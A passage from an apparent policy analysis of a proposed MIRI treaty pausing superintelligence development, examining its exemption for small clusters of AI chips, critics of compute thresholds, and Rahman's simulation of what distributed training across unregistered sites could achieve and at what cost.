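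The first of Sastry and colleagues' five principles for compute regulation is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing. They estimate that in 2022 high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Because these chips are rare and specialised, regulators can monitor them and leave almost all other chip users alone.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that training compute thresholds can single out potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities or individual researchers.

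The MIRI draft exempts individuals more reliably than universities. Sastry and colleagues were considering rules like President Biden's 2023 order, which applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. They could be confident that no university laboratory or start-up would operate at that level. MIRI's limit is more than 6,000 times lower, and a well-funded university laboratory may already be close to it. If such a laboratory bought one more eight-chip server, it would have to register its cluster and might have to move it to a monitored site. The drafters don't consider this very onerous, because the laboratory would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

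The draft still involves some intrusion. It restricts research into better training methods to keep home computers from becoming dangerous, so governments would interview AI researchers and track their work. The earlier treaty draft makes this connection explicit in If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, which restricts training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". The MIRI drafters believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. They would rather supervise that group closely than watch everyone who owns a computer, which seems better for the public, though less so for the researchers.

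### What earlier treaties left out

The drafters believe that their treaty balances effectiveness against what countries might accept, and arms control offers some precedents for a compromise of this kind. They mention the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because these were hard to detect. (The drafters bring it up in support of registering clusters in stages, but it bears on the exemption too.)

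The 1963 treaty shows that governments will sign an agreement with a large gap in it. But testing then moved underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty came into force. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground explosions at 150 kilotons, and countries did not settle the text of a complete ban until 1996. The 1963 treaty was still worth having because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but a similar move into exempt hardware would be unacceptable for a pause on superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, however, a banned training run would be illegal even on exempt chips, whereas underground tests remained legal after 1963.

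The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match. It bans chemical weapons in any amount but sets minimum quantities for declarations. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals, which include nerve agents, for research or medical purposes without declaring it. Factories must declare certain common industrial chemicals with a history of military use, such as phosgene, only if they make more than 30 tonnes a year. A hundred grams of nerve agent is dangerous, so the countries that wrote the convention evidently accepted some risk to avoid inspecting every laboratory. The MIRI draft likewise separates what it bans from what inspectors check.

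The comparison fails when small quantities are combined, because chip owners can combine their chips over a network without moving them. A thousand laboratories could legally make almost 100 kilograms of nerve agent between them, but anyone who wanted to use it as a weapon would have to collect it in one place, with a risk of discovery on every journey.

Inspectors can also visit only so many places. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, and countries have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could gather data-centre chips into a comparable number of sites, and the draft requires them to keep the number manageable. There are at least hundreds of millions of home computers, and nobody has run an inspection system on anything like that scale.

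There is much less evidence about public opinion. Pollsters do not appear to have asked people whether they would accept monitoring of their own computers to enforce an AI treaty, and no legislature seems to have voted on such a measure. The closest cases are privacy disputes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but given the government a way to obtain the keys. The plan met widespread opposition and collapsed within a few years. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child abuse before uploading them to its cloud service. It postponed the plan within a month and later dropped it.

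Both proposals had a narrow purpose that most people support, and both failed. Their failure suggests that monitoring home computers would be very unpopular today. It is weaker evidence about a world frightened enough to sign the MIRI draft, because that public would already have accepted restrictions on research and possible military strikes on data centres. The exemption plausibly makes the treaty easier to accept, but nobody has measured by how much.

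### If small hardware becomes powerful, or sites combine

The case for the exemption assumes that small amounts of hardware will stay weak and that nobody can usefully combine small sites. Shavit acknowledges that if some chips go unmonitored, his system could not detect training runs below a certain size. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could in principle train a model on many linked gaming cards, although in 2024 they considered massively decentralised training technically infeasible. If it became feasible, they expected governments to need tools other than compute regulation.

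Better training methods or better chips could make small hardware powerful. A typical home computer would have to become about 50 to 160 times faster to exceed the exempt size on its own. If its speed doubled every two years, that would take 11 to 15 years, well within the decades that the agreement might have to last. The draft restricts research into both better training methods and more powerful AI chips, and the exemption depends on both restrictions working.

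If the research restrictions fail and one home computer can train a dangerous model, it would be wrong to argue that small hardware is harmless. It would also be wrong to argue that ordinary users won't cross the limit by accident, because a limit low enough to prevent such training would catch them. Small hardware would still be hard to find, but that would now be a reason to fear for the treaty rather than to accept the gap. The moral objection to watching people's computers would remain, and governments would have to weigh it against a catastrophe that anyone could cause from home. The MIRI drafters don't say how they would make that choice, but they want to restrict research early enough that nobody has to make it.

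Combining sites weakens the case less, and mostly for small clusters of data-centre chips. The drafters' schedule gives inspectors two years to find these clusters, which would no longer make sense because two dozen of them working together without loss could reach the Strict Threshold in about a month. Governments would also learn very little from knowing that a single cluster's output is harmless, since the network's total compute is what matters. But the argument from accident would remain strong, as few people would join an illegal training network without knowing it. The power to lower the limit would become more valuable, and MIRI has already proposed a second trigger based on memory.

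Privacy would still be a reason to exempt home computers, but it is a weak reason to exempt small clusters. Sixteen H100s usually belong to a company or university that already keeps purchase records and deals with safety inspectors, so registering them would reveal little about anyone's private life. If such clusters can be combined effectively, the main remaining reason to exempt them is that inspectors would struggle to find them.

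## Two views that reject the exemption

Small clusters are hard to find, but that justifies exempting them only if the exemption is reasonably safe. Two groups of critics think it isn't. One concludes that limits on computing power cannot last, so governments shouldn't rely on them, and the other concludes that a ban has to cover much smaller amounts of hardware.

### Thresholds that stop working

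Dean Ball, an American policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, gave an early version of the first view in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote it a year before the MIRI draft and criticized ordinary regulations such as President Biden's order and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had just vetoed.

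Ball describes a dilemma for governments that set a compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, until governments feel they have to raise it. But developers also get better results from the same amount of computing, so a raised threshold misses models as capable as those it used to catch. His example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, he writes, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. (Training compute fell by less than these sizes suggest, because GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token and developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text.) OpenAI's o1 models added another problem because they seemed to do better when they had longer to reason, so a smaller model could do work that used to need a larger one.

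Only half of this dilemma applies to a pause. The MIRI drafters aren't trying to spare AI start-ups, so falling prices give the coalition little reason to raise its thresholds. Better methods are a more serious problem for a treaty than for a regulation, because the treaty has to prevent dangerous models from existing at all. Scher and colleagues concede that longer reasoning may be an early sign that progress needs less training compute, and that their plan could become inadequate if governments delay.

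Ball also worries about decentralised training. In 2024 American officials were considering rules that would make data centres check the identity of any customer renting enough computing to train a large model. Ball pointed out that evaders could learn from such a rule how to avoid it, by splitting the run among several facilities and staying below the threshold at each. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and banks use "structuring" for splitting deposits to avoid reporting. The MIRI draft makes such a split illegal, which the proposed identity rules would not have done, but inspectors might still fail to notice it.

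Ball admitted that nobody knew whether training would work across data centres with different owners, across different types of chip, or over long distances, or how many sites could take part. Covenant-72B has since been trained on hardware with different owners, and Decoupled DiLoCo has worked across two generations of chip, but it is still unclear how many sites could take part. Ball thought training was unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, in which millions of people lend their personal devices, so his argument is mostly about data-centre chips.

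He expected the methods to improve because nearly everyone in AI wanted them to. Large companies were short of electricity at any one site, start-ups and universities wanted to pool their chips, and Chinese developers had to work around American export controls. A pause would remove many of these motives, but the methods already published would remain available.

Ball thinks governments should assume that they do not control AI, and build the laws and institutions they need to live with it. He expects attempts at control to resemble the War on Drugs and drive much of the development out of sight. In 2025 he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that American rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, rather than to models above a training threshold. Such rules would cover a large company that splits its training among sites, but would do little about a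 network of small owners. The proposal is also not an attempt to stop development.

### Governing computing in general

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller (2024), who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the idea that AI is a separate thing that governments could regulate. Mueller argues that "AI" is a loose label for the latest uses of distributed computing, which depend on the same devices, networks, data and software as all other computing. Governing AI therefore means trying to govern all four, with controls on chip production, cloud companies, internet traffic and software distribution. Mueller expects such plans to be unworkable or to require an extraordinary centralisation of power.

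The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) applies this argument to a pause. Mueller's research group published it after the AI company Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The group argues that the major powers wouldn't trust each other enough to stop or to let rivals inspect their most advanced computing, and that nobody could enforce a pause on a powerful country that refused. It adds that an effective pause "would involve systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide."

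Anthropic had promised research into verification. The group doubts that this would help much because of its experience promoting a neutral international body to establish who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body needed to do, and the hard part was getting rival governments to commit to it.

If powerful countries refuse to take part, a pause fails with or without an exemption for small hardware. The objection about surveillance depends much more on where the exemption ends. Sastry and colleagues defend compute regulation on the grounds that AI compute is detectable, excludable (governments can deny people access to the chips) and quantifiable, and that few companies supply it. All four conditions hold for a data centre with 100,000 chips. Sixteen H100s in a laboratory are hard to detect, although governments can still monitor sales of new ones. Gaming cards are hard to detect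 and to withhold, because millions of people already own them. Mueller is wrong about the largest data centres, because governments can single them out without controlling computing in general. His description fits better as the monitored hardware gets smaller.

### What a leaky limit can still do

A limit that people can evade may still be worth having if evasion is slow and expensive. MIRI calls the cost of training above the thresholds at small sites "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for someone with a strong reason to do it. Some violators would pay, but others would give up or build something smaller.

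According to Epoch AI, decentralised runs in 2025 used a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, and their compute was growing 20-fold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. On these figures, the delay would be roughly 6.3 years if decentralised runs stopped growing and better methods alone closed the thousandfold gap (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000), or 1.7 years if both trends continued (60^1.7 ≈ 1,000).

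A treaty that forced violators from data centres into networks of this kind would therefore keep them at least a couple of years behind the 2025 frontier, and longer if it slowed either trend. The shorter figure is probably too pessimistic, because the 20-fold growth started from tiny experiments and happened legally.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that treaty hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can find signs of interference, rather than impossible to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on a similar principle. But tamper evidence helps only if inspectors visit the chips, and nobody would visit exempt ones.

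How reassuring a delay is depends on what people fear. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. Most people would call that a partial success. Scher and colleagues write that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", so by their standard a treaty with a similar record would have failed. If that standard is right, it makes sense to ask for a lower limit.

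### Counting the chips that nobody monitors

The case for a lower limit starts from the claim that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Suppose the world has ten million H100-equivalents and governments monitor 99% of them. The other 100,000 could fill 6,250 exempt clusters, far more than the two dozen that could, at best, break the ban in a month. If manufacturers made ninety million more chips and governments monitored every one, the unmonitored share would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but there would still be 100,000 unmonitored chips.

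Scher and colleagues use this argument against people who would track only newly made chips, but not against their own exemption, where it also seems to apply. They defend the exemption by arguing that few powerful chips will remain unregistered once governments have registered the larger clusters.

The argument also overstates the danger in one respect. If the 6,250 clusters belonged to 6,250 separate universities, no violator could simply use them all. The danger depends on how many chips one group could bring together without being caught, and the total is only an upper bound on this. A lower limit helps by reducing the number of chips a group could gather, so it may help very little if it mainly affects owners who would never have joined one.

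### A lower limit, and one that keeps falling

Most people who want stricter limits are close to MIRI. In *TIME* in March 2023, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap training compute worldwide, lowering the cap as training methods improved. His 2025 book with Nate Soares suggests allowing no more than eight advanced chips without monitoring. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website raises this limit to sixteen, and its notes describe eight as "clearly safe" and sixteen as "likely still safe for some time yet".

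A limit of eight H100s would double the time one exempt cluster needs to reach the Strict Threshold, from two years to four. It would also halve the size of the largest model the cluster has enough memory to train, to about 40–46 billion parameters. A network would need twice as many sites to train at the same speed. But the sites that trained INTELLECT-1 had exactly eight H100s each, so each would still have been exempt on its own. The limit would have to be smaller than a single standard server to cover each site individually.

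Yudkowsky's falling ceiling applies to training compute, and lowering it alone would make the exemption a bigger problem. If the ban started at 10^23 FLOP, a single exempt cluster could break it in 73 days. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. The table assumes that training methods keep improving threefold a year. The middle column gives the time sixteen H100s would need to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and the last column gives the cluster size that would keep this time at two years.

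| Years of progress | Time on 16 H100s | Limit needed (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3 days | 0.07 |

A home computer with a high-end gaming card has roughly a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, so the limit would reach such machines after about 3.5 to 4.6 years. It would reach ordinary home computers later because they are far slower. If the limit started at eight H100s, it would reach both about eight months sooner. Scher and colleagues also calculate that the size of cluster needing monitoring would shrink threefold a year, and they conclude that governments must restrict research into better methods. In their view, the limit would fall if that restriction failed. The threefold rate comes from years of open research with plenty of computing, so progress under a pause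 would probably be slower even with imperfect enforcement.

### Stopping production or destroying chips

Another option is to stop making AI chips entirely. Both MIRI treaty texts halt production only at factories that inspectors cannot monitor. A complete halt would be easier to check than a limit on small clusters, because very few factories make advanced chips. Ansari mentions a proposal to verify a factory's closure by monitoring its electricity use.

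A halt would stop the number of unmonitored chips from growing but leave existing ones in use until they wore out. It could also stop production of many ordinary devices, because the MIRI draft's definition of AI chips, read literally, includes graphics processors and neural processing units, the AI circuits built into many recent phones and laptops. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex, and governments could confine a halt to data-centre chips. Manufacturers would then go on selling gaming cards, so the halt would limit only the small-cluster gap.

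Destroying existing chips would go further still. The MIRI texts allow governments to destroy hardware as a last resort against someone trying to build superintelligence, but not as a general policy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge an argument for doing more, which is that a country that abandoned the treaty could use its existing chips at once, leaving other countries little time to intervene. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this kind of delay the basis for a pause. It argues that the limit should depend on how long a skilled team would need to break out, and that a maximum number of chips per owner is a poor way to set it.

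The drafters chose to preserve the chips because they think good verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough, and because people benefit from running existing AI models. Destroying them would also be expensive. Arms-control treaties have required governments to scrap their own ships and warheads, but companies own most AI chips, and the United States must pay compensation when it takes private property.

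Destroying chips would do little about exempt clusters. The easiest chips to destroy are those in declared data centres, which inspectors already monitor. Someone who can hide sixteen chips from inspectors can also hide them from officials sent to destroy them. Unless governments also targeted small hardware, exempt clusters would hold a larger share of the world's remaining computing power.

### The price of going lower

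Each reduction in the limit covers more owners, and the added owners have less connection to advanced AI. At sixteen H100-equivalents, the owners covered are mostly companies and well-funded laboratories. Near one, they include individual researchers with a powerful workstation, and below a third of one, they also include households with gaming computers. All of them would face registration or inspection, and some would vote against a government that required it. If countries refuse to sign a strict treaty, or abandon it after a few years, it protects people less than a looser treaty that lasts.

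Inspectors would also struggle to check thousands of laboratories. The treaty on If Anyone Builds It allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) in any one country per year, unless its Executive Council raises the number. That may be enough for suspected data centres, but not for that many laboratories. National authorities would have to do most of the checking, and rival governments would have to trust their results, which the treaty is meant to avoid.

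Ball's comparison with the War on Drugs is more convincing for small owners than for large data centres. Police can't watch every small owner, and a law that many people break in private is hard to enforce fairly. Mueller's warning is also close to what the lowest limits would require. If home computers could train dangerous models, both camps would expect an effective ban to involve control over ordinary computing. Mueller would therefore reject the ban, while someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept the control.

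### Where the views part

The two camps and the defenders of the exemption have different values, but they also disagree about four questions of fact:

1. What can small clusters of data-centre chips train together? If they lose little efficiency by working apart, a limit of eight is not much safer than sixteen. If large networks waste most of their computing, the present exemption may be adequate.
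2. What can consumer devices train? If Ball is right that training on millions of personal devices is unlikely, governments could close most of the gap without monitoring homes, and Mueller's objection would lose much of its force.
3. Would anyone find a network? Inspectors may be unable to find a single small cluster and still have a good chance of catching a conspiracy of fifty, because any participant could report it. The case for lower limits is weaker if that chance is high.
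4. Is closing the gap feasible at a cost that countries would accept? Governments would have to monitor smaller hardware, restrict research into better training methods, or both. If neither can work, people who fear superintelligence would have to choose between a leaky treaty and much harsher measures, such as ending chip production.

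## How far unregistered clusters of AI chips could go

The most detailed estimate of what small clusters could train together is the simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which MIRI published in May 2026. Its author, Robi Rahman, works at MIRI alongside the people who drafted the treaty. He found a loophole in their proposal, and MIRI has since tried to narrow it with the memory trigger. His finding counts in favour of his independence, although an organisation that wants strict limits also has some interest in showing that looser ones fail. Rahman has published the simulator's code, so sceptics can rerun it with their own assumptions.

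### The violator Rahman imagines

Rahman considers a well-funded AI developer that wants to train a model with far more compute than the ban allows, without registering any hardware. The developer buys data-centre chips, keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, and links the sites through 100 Mbit/s internet connections. Inspectors are searching for the developer. The simulation covers only the initial training on text, because that phase needs the most communication and further training is easier to spread across sites.

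The developer has about two years. Rahman takes this limit from an earlier Epoch AI model of how long a run can last before a later one, with better hardware and methods, overtakes it:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending on AI. (Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.) Today these factors are about 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which makes the longest sensible run four and a half months. For a pause, Rahman consulted the drafters and chose growth of 6%, 50% and 3% a year:

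T = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years

The 50% figure means he expects the treaty's restrictions on research to work only partly. If they worked completely, nobody would overtake the developer, and it could keep training until the risk of discovery outweighed the gain.

### From operations performed to useful training

A scattered network wastes much of its computing. The simulator starts with the raw number of operations and applies two discounts:

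C_local = C_raw × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

The first discount, η (eta), covers what the network loses by being scattered. It is the product of up to four factors, each between 0 and 1:

- **Infrequent exchange (η_H).** Sites drift apart when they train for H steps between exchanges. The factor is 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps leaves about 91% of the compute.
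- **Compression (η_comp).** Rahman allows a loss of 1% for shrinking updates 150-fold, a figure he takes from Covenant-72B.
- **Many replicas (η_rep).** Averaging updates from many copies of the model usually wastes the most. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- **Splitting the model (η_act).** This applies only if several sites hold one replica between them and compress the activations they pass along.

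The second discount, χ (chi), is the penalty for overtraining. It comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. The law predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. An efficient developer increases N and D together, at roughly 20 to 25 tokens per parameter. In a network of small sites, memory limits N, so training on more text shrinks only the last term. The simulator calculates how much compute a model of the ideal size would have needed to reach the same error, and χ is that amount divided by the compute the network used.

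For Rahman's largest run, the two discounts work out as follows:

2.5 × 10^26 × 0.39 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

1.0 × 10^26 × 0.21 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

The model in this run has 180 billion parameters and trains on 51 times the efficient amount of text. Rahman counts it as a 10^26 FLOP run, but a single data centre could produce an equally good model with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a twelfth of the operations the network performed.

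### What the hardware would cost

The table gives the cheapest network the simulator found for each level of C_local. Four of the levels match the training compute of well-known models. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates. The costs include servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff.

| C_local (FLOP) | Hardware cost | C_quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI draft's ban) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
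| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 6.6 × 10^25 (GPT-5) | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Reaching the amount of training compute that the treaty bans is cheap and hardly depends on distributed training. By the drafters' own arithmetic, one exempt cluster could do it in two years. The simulation's cost estimate is higher than the cost of one such cluster, partly because Rahman's figures imply that chips run at about 40% of their rated speed, while the drafters assumed 50%.

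Large networks are poor value. Increasing spending from $31 million to $3.8 billion, a factor of more than 120, only triples C_quality. Each dollar of hardware in the most expensive network performs about a thirteenth as many operations as in the $31 million one, presumably because sites that share a replica spend most of their time waiting for each other's data. A buyer who cared only about quality might do somewhat better than the last column shows, since Rahman chose the networks to minimise the cost of C_local.

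The treaty, however, counts every operation, including wasted ones, so a network would break the 10^24 FLOP ban before it had done 10^24 FLOP of useful training. Breaking the ban would therefore cost slightly less than Rahman estimates, though training a powerful model would cost much more than Rahman's larger estimates suggest.

The hardware cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on connection speed, falling to $13 million at 1 Gbit/s and rising to $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. At 100 Mbit/s, Rahman estimates that a scattered network costs about three times as much as a central one. Latency makes almost no difference, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel.

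He also argues that a shorter run would not change the result, because even in six months these networks would pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins. That is true of the MIRI draft's ban for a $31 million network, which would perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The $1.6 million network would perform only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including some with higher bans, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27. The $31 million network would break the 10^25 ban. None of Rahman's networks comes near 10^27, but he assumed MIRI's small sites for all of them. In the two proposals with 10^27 bans, licensing starts at 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second (about 100 or 1,000 H100s), so unlicensed sites could be larger, and Rahman finds that costs rise much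 less steeply with larger sites.

### Whether it would be a frontier model

Rahman's own figures don't support his conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The networks that match the compute of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5 before the overtraining penalty have only 37%, 32% and 29% of it, respectively, after the penalty. Even the $3.8 billion network only equals the compute estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-5 used about three times as much compute and was nine months old when the paper appeared.

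Rahman offers a partial answer by arguing that the penalty is too harsh on modest overtraining. Developers often overtrain on purpose because a smaller model costs less to run, and they can spend some of the savings on letting it reason for longer. This argument is good for the $6 million network, whose model trains on 1.4 times the efficient amount of text, but weak for a model trained on 51 times that amount.

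Better training methods offer a stronger defence of the claim. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2026 would achieve as much as about 6 × 10^25 a year earlier, which is close to the compute used to train GPT-5. But the developer would have to know the leading companies' unpublished methods, and its model would arrive two years after the run began. It would be fairer to say that several billion dollars might buy a model as capable as the frontier was a year before the run started.

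The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is more accurate, because at that scale the network loses almost nothing to overtraining. But DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and gets more out of each operation than a conventional model does. Memory is still the obstacle to copying that design on a network, while averaging doesn't seem to be one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes mixture-of-experts models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token, which eight replicas trained about as well as an ordinary cluster did.

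A treaty can fail even if no one matches the frontier. The $31 million network would produce the equivalent of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP of efficient training, more than six times the MIRI draft's limit. Barnett (2026), one of Rahman's colleagues, is more cautious about whether such a model would be dangerous. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, he cites Rahman's paper but describes training catastrophically dangerous models across exempt clusters as something that would become possible if the techniques advanced. The two positions are compatible because the drafters set their threshold low as a precaution, so a model can exceed it without being catastrophic.

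### How far the estimates outrun the evidence

Rahman fitted his main loss factors to experiments with up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 replicas. He says his simulated networks extrapolate from these results by 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of replicas. The largest model in his tables has 310 billion parameters, about twenty times 16 billion, so the factor of 300 must be relative to smaller models in the fit. He says he usually erred towards pessimism when extrapolating.

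Some of these estimates extrapolate further than others. Passing 10^24 FLOP takes a model only slightly larger than Covenant-72B, whose training run used half that much compute, so this estimate is close to what people have already achieved. The $31 million estimate is a moderate extrapolation, with about twice as many replicas as the experiments behind the fit and a model ten times larger. The billion-dollar estimates depend on thousands of sites working together in pipelines, and nobody has tried anything similar. With pessimistic values for long pipelines, C_quality falls by 49% in a network of 2,000 sites.

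Rahman checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, a run he hadn't used to build it. The run compressed its updates about nine times more than he had allowed for, with little harm, so he raised his compression setting to match. It tested a large model with few replicas, as each round used only about 17 updates.

Rahman's speed assumptions also look too generous. Covenant's chips ran at about a quarter of their rated 16-bit speed, or an eighth of their 8-bit speed, while most of Rahman's networks need 40% of the 8-bit speed. A network that did no better than Covenant would need more than three times the hardware for the same result. A better-organised run could probably close some of that gap.

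The scaling law is uncertain too. DeepMind's researchers fitted it to models of up to 280 billion parameters and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so most of the table lies beyond their data. Rahman points out that the error could be in either direction.

He admits to three assumptions that favour the violator. Sites never finish late or fail, the developer is willing to risk discovery for two years, and it never runs out of good text. The last is the most doubtful. Rahman puts the need at "tens of trillions" of tokens for the largest runs, but his own formula gives much more:

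2.5 × 10^26 / (6 × 180 billion) ≈ 235 trillion tokens

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To train the most expensive network, a developer with a dataset of that size would have to go through it sixteen times, and a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. The simulator counts every repetition as new text, so even 2.1 × 10^25 is probably too high for that network. The $31 million run needs about 28 trillion tokens, or two passes, so repetition should reduce its learning much less.

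The prices are also open-market prices. Under the treaty, governments would monitor chip sales and send new chips to declared facilities, so anyone buying in secret would probably pay more.

### Newer evidence on many replicas

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or detailed criticism of the simulator. Koopmanschap and Barten mention low-bandwidth training as a trend that makes thresholds harder to maintain, but they don't test it. Two sets of experiments from the Mila institute in Montreal are relevant to Rahman's most important factor, the loss from averaging many replicas.

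In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained small models with up to 128 replicas, whereas earlier studies had stopped at 16 to 20. With standard DiLoCo, a model of 178 million parameters ended with an error 16.5% higher than with ordinary training. They reduced the gap to 9.7% by changing the averaging step so that a few strong directions in the combined update could not outweigh the rest.

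In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the rules by which each site turns gradients into new weights. They trained a model of 512 million parameters with 96 replicas. With AdamW, a common version of the standard optimiser, the model's error was 12% higher than in ordinary training, and with SPlus, the best alternative, it was 2.1% higher.

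A 12% increase in error is equivalent to losing most of the compute. The 512-million-parameter model trained with AdamW was worse than a 178-million-parameter model that one cluster had trained with an eighth of the compute. The SPlus result is much better, but the 2.1% figure compares it only with ordinary training that also used SPlus. Its error was about 4% higher than that of the best ordinary run in the study, which used a different optimiser. Judging by how error fell between the two model sizes, that is equivalent to losing a little over half the compute.

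The experiments also cast doubt on the usual explanation for the loss in performance. Rahman describes replicas that drift towards different solutions, so that averaging them produces a worse model than any of them. Belilovsky and colleagues averaged 64 replicas after every step, which gave them no time to drift apart, and the error with AdamW was still almost 10% higher than in ordinary training. With thirty steps between exchanges, it was 11% higher. Most of the increase seems to come from each site applying the optimiser to its own small, noisy batch before averaging.

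The penalty may look worse here than it would in a large run, because the researchers divided a fixed batch among all the replicas. Each of the 96 replicas got about 21,000 tokens per step, compared with 393,000 at each Covenant site. In both studies the penalty also shrank as the models grew. But these models are hundreds of times smaller than the ones Rahman simulates, and his largest networks have far more replicas.

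Whether better optimisers can reduce the loss from scattering chips matters most for Rahman's claim about frontier models. The $441 million network loses 85% of its operations this way. If better optimisers cut that loss to 50%, the network's model would be equivalent to one trained efficiently with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. With no loss, the figure would be 8 × 10^25, more than the estimate for GPT-5. Rahman's conclusion would then be roughly right for models of 2025, provided that the developer had enough text.

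### How fast open networks can grow

Rahman asks what money could buy. In December 2025, Epoch AI looked instead at how much computing people would actually pool over the internet, and reached a less alarming conclusion. It thinks bandwidth is unlikely to stop decentralised training from reaching frontier scale, but decentralised developers probably won't gather enough chips to get there this decade.

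Frontier training was growing 5-fold a year, and the largest decentralised runs were growing 20-fold. Epoch calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts the trends will last that long. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the useful speed of a leading data centre.

Epoch looked at two earlier projects to judge how large decentralised networks might become. Folding@home performed 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak, which would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth around $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch estimates from these cases that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years.

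That is a very wide range, and neither project trained AI models. Growth may also have slowed. Epoch put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP by May 2026. The largest published run of its type at that point was still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A few months without a record is weak evidence, since large runs are rare and take months to finish.

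The two forecasts are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both use the same 2025 study to estimate how much averaging reduces training efficiency. For the $441 million network, Epoch's rule of thumb implies that scattered training needs about 3.5 times as much compute as central training, while Rahman's factors imply 6.6 times. The forecasts differ mainly in who they assume is doing the training. Epoch considers start-ups and volunteers, who have little reason to spend billions on an inefficient network when large companies can build data centres. Rahman considers a developer that has no such alternative because the treaty bars it from using data centres.

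A pause would therefore remove Epoch's main reason for expecting these networks to stay small, which is that central training is a better use of money. It would also remove much of what has made them grow, because the start-ups behind the record runs recruit participants openly and publish their results, which a network breaking a treaty could not do.

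## How far consumer devices could go

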